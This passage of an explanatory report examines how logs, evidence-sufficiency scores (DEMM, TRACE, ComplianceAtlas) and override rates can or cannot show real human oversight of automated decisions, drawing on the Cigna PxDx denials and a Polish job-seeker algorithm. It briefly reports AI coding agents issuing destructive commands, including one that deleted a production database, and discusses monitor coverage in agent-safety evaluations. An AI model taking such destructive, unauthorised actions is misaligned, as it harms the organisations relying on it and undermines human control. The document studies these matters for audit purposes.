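The schema would supply part of what Janssen finds missing from a bare log. Transitions of authority show who could decide at a given moment, though an auditor would also need to know how much time that person had. Comparing declared and observed roles may be the most valuable addition. If the log shows that letters were sent before anyone confirmed them, the bank cannot describe its tool as advisory, even if its policy documents do.

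According to the paper, ordinary logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 in high-risk work of this kind. This is a demanding interpretation, because the article does not expressly require a record of what the reviewer did. So far, the schema has only been illustrated, using an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. Neither example measures whether auditors reach better conclusions with the extra fields. Reviewers can also click through a checkpoint without considering the case, which adds a log entry but does not help the applicant.

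### What stays outside the record

A log cannot record whether the reviewer was paying attention. If a file stays open for five minutes, the reviewer may have read it or left the desk. The bank could film the reviewer or track their eye movements, but this would be intrusive and would still show only where they looked. The reason code is also weak evidence of understanding, because the reviewer may have copied it from the tool's explanation.

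Conversations outside the system can make a review better or worse than it looks in the log. The entry would be the same whether the reviewer pressed "confirm" after getting excellent advice from a colleague on how to treat seasonal earnings, or after hearing a manager remark that the department had too many overrides this month.

*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna, a large US health insurer, tracks how many minutes its staff doctors spend on coverage decisions. Debby Day, one of those doctors, said her bosses cared more about speed than about being right. Day was catching errors in files that nurses had prepared. In one case, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient when it was her newborn who needed an evaluation for epilepsy, a mistake that would almost certainly have led to a denial. Day said managers did not want to hear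 about the errors and warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job if she did not work faster. Someone who saw only the recorded minutes might mistake a faster doctor for a more efficient one.

### Thirty hours for a thousand cases

A log can sometimes prove that a reviewer was not careful, by showing that they had too little time to read carefully. Even when a reviewer had plenty of time, the log cannot prove that they were careful, because they may not have spent that time reading.

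Suppose the bank's reviewer spends 30 hours a week on the 1,000 cases, an average of at most 108 seconds per case. If reading a full file takes at least five minutes, the reviewer can read at most 360 files in full, so at least 640 applicants get less than a full review. For this calculation, the auditor needs only the number of cases, the working hours and a realistic minimum reading time.

The limit of 360 is generous, since it leaves no time at all for the other 640 cases. Let *T* be the total time, *n* the number of cases, *r* the time for a full reading and *s* the time for every other case. The number of files the reviewer could have read in full, *x*, then has an upper limit:

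*x* ≤ (*T* − *sn*) / (*r* − *s*)

If each of the other cases takes 10 seconds, the limit falls to (108,000 − 10,000) / 290, or 337 files.

The result depends on facts the auditor has to check outside the log. If two people shared account R-07 and each worked 30 hours, the limit would double from 360 to 720. The five-minute estimate should come from timing experienced credit officers with real files, because a bank that assumed 90 seconds would find no problem. The calculation also doesn't identify which files the reviewer skipped or show that the decisions were wrong, since some applications may be simple enough to review in a minute.

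Total time over a longer period is safer evidence than the gaps between individual clicks. If the log shows twenty confirmations within a minute, the reviewer may have studied all twenty files beforehand and entered the decisions together. That explanation fails if the whole week was too short to read the files. Review times are also a common general indicator of oversight quality, but that use requires much more interpretation than checking whether there was enough time for the reading.

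### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known real example of this reasoning comes from Cigna, where Day worked. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The software compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that the insurer does not consider medically necessary. A company doctor then signs off the denials. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described approving the denials in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

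Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds, but the number of denials allows a separate check. The company gave its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. ProPublica found that one doctor had denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Working around the clock for all 59 days, the doctor would have had 42 seconds per claim. Working eight hours every weekday, the doctor would have had just under ten. The calculation relies on the scorecard being accurate. Former doctors told ProPublica that the scorecard numbers represented total denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

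Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected requests without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. According to the company, PxDx covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid the vast majority of the claims it reviewed. Cigna also said that the software was used only after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care, and that denials through PxDx made up less than 1% of all the company's claims. Whether or not PxDx counts as AI, the case is relevant because a person was approving a computer's recommendations.

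Cigna gave its most detailed account of the doctors' work in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. The company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could then approve the denial. According to Cigna, the doctors could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

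This reply changes what the timing can disprove. Nobody can read 121,000 patient files in two months, so if the review was supposed to include the file, it did not take place for most of those claims. Comparing two codes with a policy takes much less time. A doctor might do it in ten seconds when the mismatch is obvious, though 1.2 seconds would hardly be enough to read the codes. The dispute is therefore about both how long the doctors spent and what kind of review Cigna owed its customers.

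The timing doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong either. ProPublica reported that Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent doctor read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Appeals would provide this kind of check on few other denials, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Those who do appeal may well have stronger cases than the rest.

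### Missing letters and the lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the plain language of the plans did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

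At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish what the doctors had done. The judge also interpreted the wording of particular insurance plans, and the ruling has no direct bearing on the EU's AI Act. But the judge did reject the idea that a click is enough when someone has promised a decision by a human expert. However, the judge dismissed the patients' claims for the benefits themselves because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment.

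The same ruling shows how much can depend on whether records are complete. Cigna submitted a statement from one of its medical officers that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the healthcare provider. The company had no such letters for three of the six patients, so the officer concluded that PxDx had never been used to review their insurance claims. The patients alleged that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of the system but offered no evidence. The judge accepted Cigna's account and dismissed the three patients' legal claims about PxDx.

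The absence of a letter proves that PxDx was not involved only if the system always produces one. Cigna could check this in its own systems, but the patients had little way to check before the company had to hand over documents. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a wider problem, in which some insurers deny that an algorithm handled the claims at all and patients struggle to prove otherwise.

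In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but again denied that it was an algorithm. By August 2026, the company had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Lawyers had also begun questioning Cigna's witnesses under oath, in coordination with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. The two sides proposed a March 2027 end to arguments over whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected patients. The court's schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027.

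## How do tools turn logs into an evidence score, and what does the score mean?

Some tools score evidence sufficiency, which is whether the stored records are enough to answer a specific question about a specific decision. A bank that makes 1,000 lending decisions a week could use such a score to estimate in advance whether its records would answer an investigator's questions. Finding the answers afterward can be slow, as in the Cigna case, where lawyers have spent more than three years establishing how the insurer handled its denials. A high score means that someone could later reconstruct what happened, but it is weak evidence of how well the reviewer did the job.

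### How DEMM grades a decision

The Decision Evidence Maturity Model (DEMM) is a detailed example. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) presents it as a way to find out what people can establish about a past decision from the surviving records. Solozobov, an independent researcher, developed DEMM for AI agents, but its main steps also fit a simple recommendation tool like the bank's.

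The same records can be enough to answer one question but not another. The bank's log shows which account confirmed the refusal in case L-20417, but not which version of the lending policy applied. DEMM therefore treats sufficiency as a relation, S(*Q*, *P*, *E*), between a question *Q* that an outsider is entitled to ask, a property *P* of the decision, and the set *E* of surviving records.

The accompanying open-source software first translates records from different systems into a common format. It then works through six steps:

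1. It collects the translated records.
2. It puts them in order, using timestamps or recorded links between events.
3. It assembles them into chains and rejects any record that it cannot attribute.
4. It finds the decision within each chain by looking for signs such as a human intervention, a call to an outside tool or a policy rule taking effect.
5. It matches the records to properties of the decision.
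6. It reports a grade for each property and recommends what to record in future.

The fourth step is easy at the bank, where every application has a case number. It is much harder for an agent that acts continuously, because it may be unclear where one decision ends and the next begins.

DEMM defines eight properties: who acted, on whose authority, what the action was allowed to cover, which policy applied, what the decision was based on, which data or resources it touched, which versions were in use, and how strongly the record is verified. The released software merges the first two and replaces the last two with the action that resulted and the state of affairs afterwards, so it grades seven properties.

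A property earns 1 point if the records fully establish it, 0.5 by default if they establish part of it, and 0 if they cannot establish it. There is also an "opaque" grade for reasoning that nobody can inspect, and this earns 1 point. A fifth grade, for records that contradict each other, exists on paper, but the software does not yet use it. Someone applying the grades by hand to the invented entry for case L-20417 might get this result:

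| Property | What the log entry holds | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and authority | Account R-07, but not its powers | Partial | 0.5 |
| Limits on the action | Model version 4.2, but not what the tool was allowed to do | Partial | 0.5 |
| Policy basis | Nothing about the lending policy in force | Unfillable | 0 |
| Basis of the decision | Reasoning that nobody can inspect | Opaque | 1 |
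| Data and resources | The case number, but not the payslips | Partial | 0.5 |
| Resulting action | Refusal, confirmed | Full | 1 |
| State afterwards | Nothing about the letter | Unfillable | 0 |

The software then averages the points to get a completeness score:

completeness = total points / 7 = 3.5 / 7 = 50%

### Two ways to combine the grades

The oddest part of the calculation is that it automatically gives a full point for opaque reasoning, which raises every score. Solozobov argues that trying to reconstruct a model's internal reasoning confuses governance with explanation. The software looks instead for the "authorisation envelope", meaning the inputs the model had, the constraints on it and the outputs open to it. This is a sensible substitute for judging whether an action stayed within its permitted limits.

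Solozobov also graded three publicly reported incidents in which AI coding agents issued destructive commands, including one in July 2025 when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. For each incident, the public reports fully established two of the seven properties, partly established two for half credit, and could not establish another two. The seventh property, the agent's opaque reasoning, received full credit, so each incident scored (2 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 7, or 57.1%. Without that credit, each would have scored 42.9%. The reports could not establish the limits on the agent's actions, which are part of the envelope that is supposed to stand in for the reasoning.

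An average score can also be high when an essential record is missing. If the bank recorded everything except the lending policy, it would score 6/7, or 86%, and still be unable to show that the refusal followed the policy. Solozobov acknowledges this problem, and DEMM's separate scale of maturity levels addresses it by using the lowest grade instead of the average.

The scale has five levels. At the first, staff assemble evidence by hand when somebody challenges a decision. At the second, the organisation has documented procedures and committees, but staff still reconstruct decisions by hand. At the third, the software captures the named properties by design. At the fourth, the organisation has tested its records against a set of likely questions, and at the fifth, it continuously monitors whether they remain sufficient. Each property gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest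 among the properties that the investigator's questions depend on. This minimum is more useful than an average to anyone facing a specific question, but Solozobov has not yet calibrated the thresholds between levels.

### The container fallacy

Solozobov calls logs, ledgers and similar records "containers" of evidence. The "container fallacy" is assuming that an organisation has enough evidence for an audit because it has these records. For example, a bank manager would commit this fallacy by answering "we log everything" when asked whether the bank can show that a refusal was authorised.

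The mistake is easy to make because a container often holds evidence about something close to the question. Suppose a security filter checks every command that an AI agent issues, and it allows one that deletes a database. The filter's log shows only that it allowed the command, not what happened to the database. Solozobov surveyed seven kinds of container and found that each had a similar gap alongside its strength. Signed delegation records, for instance, can prove that someone gave an agent authority, but they don't show what the agent did with it.

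The underlying idea is the same as Janssen's criterion that a record must contain whatever the answer depends on. Solozobov also tries to measure how often simple checks are wrong about whether a record meets this criterion.

### Testing the checks on 64 invented cases

Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, compares several methods of judging whether records are sufficient. The benchmark has 64 synthetic cases, which use eight kinds of record. In eight cases the record is complete. In each of the other 56, a program has damaged the record in one of seven ways:

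- removing the evidence of who authorised the action;
- removing the policy;
- removing the model version and similar context;
- making the recorded identities conflict;
- dropping some of the links between events;
- keeping only the final action;
- keeping only documents written afterwards.

Only the eight complete records are truly sufficient. An overclaim is a verdict that evidence is sufficient when something needed for the answer is missing, and the overclaim rate is the share of all verdicts that are overclaims:

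overclaim rate = cases wrongly called sufficient / all cases judged

Three of the checks test only whether a certain kind of record is present. One looks for a trace, which is a record of steps linked to the decision, another for a record that fits a valid schema, or format, and the third for a ledger entry, such as one with a signature or a hash chain. The table compares these checks with Solozobov's proposed scorer, two stricter checks, and two trivial rules that each give the same answer every time.

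| Method | Called sufficient | Overclaims | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "sufficient" | 64 | 56 | 87.5% |
| Trace present | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Valid schema present | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Ledger entry present | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Checklist of four kinds of document | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Validator for the record's own format | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Proposed scorer | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Always "insufficient" | 0 | 0 | 0% |

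The last row shows that the overclaim rate alone is not enough to judge a tool. A tool that always answers "insufficient" never overclaims, but it also rejects all eight sufficient records. Solozobov therefore also reports the underclaim rate, the share of sufficient records that a method rejects. It is 100% for the tool that always answers "insufficient" and 0% for every other method in the table.

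The trace, schema and ledger checks all failed in every case where the evidence of authority was missing, the policy was missing or the identities conflicted. These are serious gaps for anyone investigating human oversight. At the bank, they would mean the log doesn't show whether R-07 could override the tool, which lending rules applied, or which of two people made the decision.

### The stricter checks did as well as the scorer

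The two stricter checks, a checklist and a validator, gave the same 64 verdicts as the proposed scorer. A record passes the checklist only if it comes with a description of the model, an audit trail, a map of where information came from and a compliance package. The validator checks whether a record follows the rules of its format, for example whether its chain of signatures is intact.

A checklist of four kinds of document made no mistakes in these 64 cases, even though it only counts containers, and this weakens the case against counting them. But in these cases, all four appeared together only when nothing was missing. A real bank could keep all four for every loan and still not know which lending policy applied on 14 October. Solozobov warns that a full checklist can miss such gaps, but none of the cases tests this.

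The proposed scorer's supposed advantage is that it shows where the gap in the evidence is, but it did this poorly. It graded eight properties in each of the 64 cases and got 288 of the 512 grades right, or 56.25%. For this measure, Solozobov reduces each grade to sufficient or insufficient, so random guessing would get about half right. The scorer graded every property correctly in the complete records, but only a quarter of them in records where identities conflicted. It did worst on what the action was allowed to cover, which it graded correctly in 16 of the 64 cases.

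A scorer can reach the right verdict on a case while misjudging most of its properties, because one failed property is enough to make the whole case insufficient. If the bank's log lacked the lending policy, the scorer might correctly judge the log insufficient but report that the model version is missing. The bank would then spend money recording the model version, which was already in its log.

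### How far the rates apply to real logs

The 75% overclaim rate depends heavily on the mix of cases, and Solozobov deliberately made seven out of eight insufficient, so it doesn't estimate how often real organisations overrate their evidence. If a bank had 1,000 records and 100 were damaged in the same seven ways, in equal numbers, the trace check would wrongly approve about 86 of them, an overclaim rate of 8.6%. The rate would be lower because a smaller share of the records were bad, even though the check was no better at catching them.

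The labels come from rules as well. Solozobov wrote a program that damages each record and then labels its properties according to the damage. The paper reports perfect agreement between two sets of labels, but both come from mechanically applying the same rules, so the agreement shows only that the program is consistent. Human experts might disagree about whether a partly recorded approval is sufficient, and nobody has yet asked them. The scorer also made no errors partly because its default answer is "insufficient".

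Solozobov alone designed the method, the benchmark and the proposed scorer, and neither DEMM paper uses logs from a working organisation. He acknowledges these limits. In the benchmark paper, he describes the simple checks as deliberately weak and accepts that the main claim would need weakening if such checks rarely overclaimed on real records. The data and code are public, so others can test better scorers on the same cases. For now, the results are good evidence that the presence of a log proves little, but they only weakly support any particular way of scoring one.

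### Full marks for an unread file

A scorer that graded every property correctly could still fail to detect a token review. Suppose the bank adds everything missing from the entry for case L-20417: the payslips, the lending policy in force that day, R-07's powers, the limits on the tool and a copy of the letter. All seven properties now earn a full point, and the score rises from 50% to 100%, even if the review was a token one.

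Suppose the reviewer spent the 72 seconds between the recommendation and the confirmation answering a friend's message and never opened the file. Every record would still be accurate. R-07 had the authority to grant the loan, the policy applied and the letter went out. The score should stay at 100%, because no property depends on whether the reviewer weighed the merits.

For the "basis of the decision", stored payslips show only what information was available. The software gives reasoning a full point in every scenario, including those where a person supervises the AI system.

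A careless approval could raise the score. Solozobov tested DEMM on 140 synthetic scenarios. Among agents working within a single software platform, those that needed a person's approval averaged 94.3% for completeness, compared with 85.0% for single agents that didn't need approval. According to Solozobov, explicit approvals help establish who acted. They do this whether or not the person approving has read the file. The same person wrote the scenarios and the grading rules, so the size of the difference may not carry over to real systems, but explicit approvals would still help establish who acted.

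*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, April 2026) brings together Solozobov's earlier work on evidence for automated decisions. Solozobov notes that the value of a human override depends on whether it is substantive or ceremonial, and that "the framework cannot distinguish these from trace data alone". The same must be true of confirmations, which are even easier to give without thinking because they leave the recommendation unchanged.

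The April paper also shows that a human reviewer's effect on a score depends heavily on which properties are counted. It scores each type of system by the share of six properties that the system records without extra equipment. A machine-learning model with a human reviewer records one of the six and scores 0.17. A model combined with fixed rules scores 0.50, although human review is not compulsory. The rules leave a clear record of which threshold triggered which action, whereas a reviewer's criteria may never be written down. The bank could therefore raise its score by replacing the reviewer with a rule, which would improve its records but leave nobody overseeing individual decisions. Solozobov cautions that the score does not directly measure whether governance is adequate.

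A record can also be complete and show no sign that the decision was wrong. In one of the April paper's examples, a fraud detection system works from outdated data and gives a transaction a risk score of 0.62, when correct data would have produced 0.85. The lower score is below the review threshold, so nobody reviews the transaction. Its record has no gaps and looks the same as the record of a harmless one.

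### Questionnaires as evidence of oversight

Other tools start from different material. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, describe software that reads an organisation's answers to a compliance questionnaire and assigns codes to the gaps it finds. Five of the codes concern human oversight:

- **H-G1:** oversight measures are missing or only partly in place.
- **H-G2:** no interface lets the overseer understand the system and intervene.
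- **H-G3:** the overseer cannot disregard, override and reverse outputs quickly enough.
- **H-G4:** the system does not notify anyone automatically.
- **H-G5:** overseers lack information about what the system can do, where it fails and how to interpret its output.

Five more codes cover logging problems, such as missing event types or logs kept for less than six months. The software first searches each answer for phrases that suggest a gap, such as a statement that nobody monitors the system. A language model interprets answers that the rules cannot settle. The software then compares all the answers and removes any gap that another answer clearly contradicts.

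Driouich and colleagues tested this on 41 questionnaire items about nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. The software found 86.5% of these gaps, and 80% of the gaps it reported were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.831, compared with 0.533 for the best alternative method. The software was perfect at spotting logs kept for too short a time, because it only had to compare a number with the six-month minimum. For poorly informed overseers (code H-G5), its F1 score was 0.68. All the oversight gaps came from just two of the nine systems, so the test is weak evidence of how well the oversight codes work in general.

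The codes are closer to the requirements of Article 14 than DEMM's properties are, since they cover the interface, the power to intervene and the overseer's knowledge. But the software's only input is the organisation's description of itself. The bank could truthfully answer that its reviewer has an override button, annual training and a clear explanation of every risk score. The software would then report no oversight gaps, even if the reviewer never opened a file. The expert labels don't solve this problem, because the experts judged the same written answers.

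### Escalation logs and explanations

*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) is a set of tools that mainly measures whether an organisation can explain its AI system's decisions. Its central score is the share of sampled decisions for which no available explanation meets a chosen quality threshold. If the risk becomes too high, TRACE sends critical decisions to a person and logs this. Pathak presents the log as evidence for Article 14(1), on human oversight, and the audit trail of automatic referrals as evidence for Article 14(5).

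An escalation log can show that a case reached a reviewer's queue, but not that the reviewer then made a better decision than the system. TRACE also includes a monthly check on whether experts find the explanations acceptable. But an expert may accept a clear explanation of a wrong decision, so high acceptance does not mean that reviewers catch mistakes.

Pathak's legal mapping also misdescribes Article 14(5), which contains the two-person rule for remote biometric identification, as a requirement for the power to override anomalous outputs. A compliance team that copied the mapping could file its evidence under the wrong duty. The paper also states that Article 14 became enforceable on 2 August 2026, although the EU had postponed that date in July.

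The case study covers a single fraud detection system over twelve months. By the end, 23% of the sampled decisions lacked an adequate explanation. According to the paper, 78% of these involved transactions above $10,000, which made up 12% of the total volume. These figures cannot all describe the full set of transactions, because 78% of 23% is about 18%, which is more than 12%. The weekly samples deliberately overrepresented large transactions, which may explain the mismatch. If so, 23% overstates the problem across the whole system.

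### Scores for AI safety tests

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, applies the same general approach to tests of whether AI agents behave safely. Two tests may both report that an agent resisted an attack, while only one kept enough records for anyone to check this. The proposed metric divides the number of required pieces of evidence in the record by the total number required:

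*r* = pieces present / pieces required

The overall score is the lowest *r* among the properties that the claim depends on, so a strong record of one property cannot make up for a missing record of another. The eight properties include the agent's actions, its permissions and what the monitor could see. Human approval counts only as one possible link in the chain of responsibility, so it helps to establish who was responsible, but its quality does not affect the score.

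The released software is simpler and averages twelve checks, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. In a demonstration on four sets of records, scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833. The highest went to an example that Solozobov built by hand. Two real records, from a coding session and a web research task, each scored 0.458. The coding record did not identify who or what had judged the agent's work. The web research record did, but its account of messages and actions was deficient. An auditor who saw only the scores would not know that the records had different problems.

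Of the twelve checks, one gives credit for context that the operator supplies during scoring, and another for the tool's own statement of what remains uncertain. Neither measures the original record. Without these two checks, the coding session's score would fall from 0.458 to 0.35. Solozobov acknowledges that the average mixes different kinds of information and that counting only evidence from the trace would be stricter.

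The same software can check whether an automated monitor scored every risky action. In one invented example, the monitor scored one of three risky actions, so coverage was 0.333 and the test failed. In another, it scored all three and the test passed. The results include a warning that coverage is "NOT whether the monitor's judgment was correct". A similar check at the bank would report full coverage if the reviewer had pressed a button for all 1,000 recommendations.

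### What the tools disclaim

The tools' developers do not claim that a good score settles the legal question. Solozobov states that passing DEMM-Bench cannot certify compliance with the AI Act, because that would require a qualified assessment of the facts and the law. Driouich and colleagues warn against false assurance and describe their software's output as a starting point for human review. Pathak writes that TRACE's legal mapping is not legal advice.

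These limits are easy to miss when a dashboard shows the score without the paper's explanation. A manager who sees "evidence complete: 100%" might think that the bank had complied with Article 14. A more accurate label would be "The records identify the account, its authority and the policy."

### Twelve AI Act compliance checkers

Many organisations will first encounter automated compliance advice through a public website. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues examined the quality of this advice in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (September 2026). One checker they studied had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

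The researchers searched for checkers as a software developer might, using Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store for custom versions of ChatGPT. They found 45 and selected 12 that were publicly accessible, reasonably popular, able to perform an assessment and up to date with the final text of the Act. Their providers included companies, non-profits, academics and the European Commission. Eight checkers were questionnaires, two were chat assistants, and two analysed technical material such as a model's test results or documentation.

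Tao and colleagues then wrote six scenarios that fall under different parts of the Act:

- an employer that uses emotion recognition at work, which is prohibited;
- software that screens job applicants' CVs, which is high-risk;
- an online shop's chatbot, which has transparency duties;
- a company that provides a general-purpose AI model;
- an email spam filter, which carries minimal risk;
- a model used only for research, which is outside the Act's scope.

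They entered each scenario into the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. Two researchers independently rated the features of all 12 checkers and resolved their disagreements through discussion.

Quality varied widely. Reports usually gave a risk category and a list of obligations, but often did not establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, which have different duties. Many used uncertain or conditional language. The recommendations often repeated the law without explaining who should do what, or which documents and controls they would need. The checkers covered the rules on risk classification more consistently than duties such as data governance, robustness and cybersecurity. The researchers concluded that current checkers are useful only for early orientation and that relying on them could create a "false sense of compliance".

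The study is a reasonable test of the advice a non-lawyer might receive, but only one of its six scenarios involved a high-risk system, the category to which Articles 12 and 14 apply. The researchers did not calculate how often their independent ratings agreed. They first inspected the checkers in September 2025, and some may have improved since.

The questionnaires rely on what users report about their systems, so their evidence about the reviewer's work is even less direct than evidence from a tool that reads runtime logs.

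## What do override rates and review times reveal?

A log can be used to calculate each reviewer's override rate, which is the share of recommendations the reviewer overrides, and the time the reviewer spends on each case. The bank can calculate both every week at almost no cost. They can help an auditor decide where to look, but although they seem to measure quality, neither is enough to work out how many of the tool's mistakes a reviewer catches.

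### One equation, too many unknowns

Some overrides correct a wrong recommendation, and others spoil a right one. Let *p* be the tool's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. The hit rate *h* is the share of the wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false alarm rate *f* is the share of the right ones that the reviewer overrides. Out of *N* recommendations, *pN* are wrong, and the reviewer overrides *pNh* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are right, and the reviewer overrides (1 − *p*)*Nf* of those. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives the override rate *r*:

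*r* = *p*·*h* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

The log supplies only *r*. The other three quantities depend on which recommendations were wrong, and the log doesn't contain the ground truth.

Suppose that 50 of the bank's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that two reviewers each go through all 1,000:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Right recommendations overridden, out of 950 | 10 | 45 |
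| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 90 |

Two reviewers can have identical override rates but leave different numbers of wrong decisions. In this example, both review the same set of AI decisions, 50 of which are wrong. Reviewer A misses 10 mistakes and adds 10, which leaves 20 wrong decisions. Reviewer B misses 45 and adds 45, which leaves 90, more than the 50 there would have been without any review.

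Finding out the tool's error rate would not settle the matter. Rearranging the equation gives:

*h* = (*r* − (1 − *p*)·*f*) / *p*

When *r* and *p* are both 5%, this becomes *h* = 1 − 19*f*. The hit rate is then 100% if the reviewer overrides no correct recommendations, and zero if they override 5.3% of the correct recommendations.

An independent estimate of the error rate *p* does, however, limit how high the hit rate can be. Each override corrects at most one error, so the hit rate is at most *r*/*p*. If a panel of credit officers finds that 5% of the recommendations are wrong and a reviewer overrides only 1%, the reviewer catches at most a fifth of the errors. A reviewer who overrides 15% must be overriding at least 100 correct recommendations in every 1,000, because only 50 are wrong.

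The auditor can also learn something by having the panel decide only the overridden cases again, which means 50 files instead of 1,000. The bank has two possible decisions, so each correct override removes a mistake and each incorrect one adds a mistake. The share of wrong decisions after review, *e*, is:

*e* = *p* − *p*·*h* + (1 − *p*)·*f* = *p* + *r* − 2*p*·*h*

Review therefore improves on the tool only if *p*·*h* is more than half of *r*, which means that more than half of the overrides are correct. Reviewer A passes this test with 40 correct overrides out of 50, and reviewer B fails with 5. The test counts a bad loan and an unfair refusal as equally serious. It also does not measure how many mistakes the reviewer missed, because those are among the 950 confirmed cases.

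### A low rate with a good tool

Now suppose the software firm improves the tool until only 0.5% of its recommendations are wrong, or 5 in 1,000. A perfect reviewer would override those five, for an override rate of 0.5%. Someone who pressed "confirm" 1,000 times without reading the recommendations would have a rate of zero. The two logs would differ by only five clicks, so a low override rate alone does not prove that the review was superficial. Likewise, a programmer who approves nearly everything an AI coding agent proposes may be reviewing it carefully.

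Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 recommendations and five are wrong. If a manager treats a 5% override rate as the sign of a healthy review, a reviewer would have to override 50 recommendations to meet it, including at least 45 correct ones. This would result in at least 45 wrong decisions, compared with five if the reviewer had accepted every recommendation.

### The Polish employment service's 0.58%

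Some low override rates reflect how an organisation treats overrides more than how good its software is. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), studied the algorithm that sorted Polish job seekers into three categories of support. According to ministry figures they cite, counsellors changed the category in 0.58% of cases. Only 49.3% of counsellors had ever changed one.

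Chance explains some of the difference between counsellors. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If all counsellors had been equally willing to change a category, one with 234 cases would still have had a 26% chance of never doing so (0.9942^234). The actual share of counsellors who never changed one was about twice that, so they probably did differ in their willingness, although uneven caseloads could account for part of the gap.

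Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska partly blame the record-keeping for the low rate. Counsellors who changed a category had to spend time typing a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that the system registers all changes. This looks like the deterrent Sterz and colleagues warned about.

The override rate also missed much of the counsellors' influence, because they exercised it before the algorithm produced a result. Of the algorithm's 24 questions, the system answered eight from existing data. The counsellor answered the rest during an interview, choosing from preset answers that the job seeker could not see. The question about what made it difficult to take up work had 22 possible answers, but homelessness was not among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people if the main obstacle seemed to be the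 lack of an address. That choice could affect the person's score, but it would not be counted as an override.

*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), a later article by the same two researchers, describes staff who were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others used its result as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the result to suit what the unemployed person expected, which counts as an override just as correcting a mistake does.

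The limit *r*/*p* still applies. If the algorithm put one person in twenty in the wrong category, counsellors corrected at most 11.6% of those errors by changing the result. But the true error rate would be hard to establish, because there is no obvious ground truth for a person's "employment potential", which the categories were supposed to reflect.

### Drug alerts that doctors usually override

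Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies, excessive doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. Much of this software follows fixed rules and would not usually be called AI, but the doctor is in a similar position to the bank's reviewer. The software recommends a change, and the doctor can override it by prescribing the drug anyway. Researchers have reviewed patients' records to judge whether such overrides were appropriate, which gives a rare chance to compare override rates with the quality of the decisions.

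How often people override alerts is only loosely related to how often they are right to do so. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. In one study of intensive care, doctors overrode 93% of dose warnings, and 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate. In a study of outpatient clinics, prescribers overrode 78.2% of warnings about patients with poor kidney function, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. An auditor who looked only at override rates would have investigated the intensive care doctors first, even though far more of their overrides were appropriate.

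The override rate also depends on which alerts are counted. Poly and colleagues list a rate of 46.2% for an inpatient study that covered several kinds of alert. Becker's Hospital Review, reporting on what appears to be the same study, gives 73.3% for three kinds.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, provide enough detail to fill in the whole equation. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse examined 382 alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. They judged both whether the alert was right for the patient and whether the doctor had responded well:

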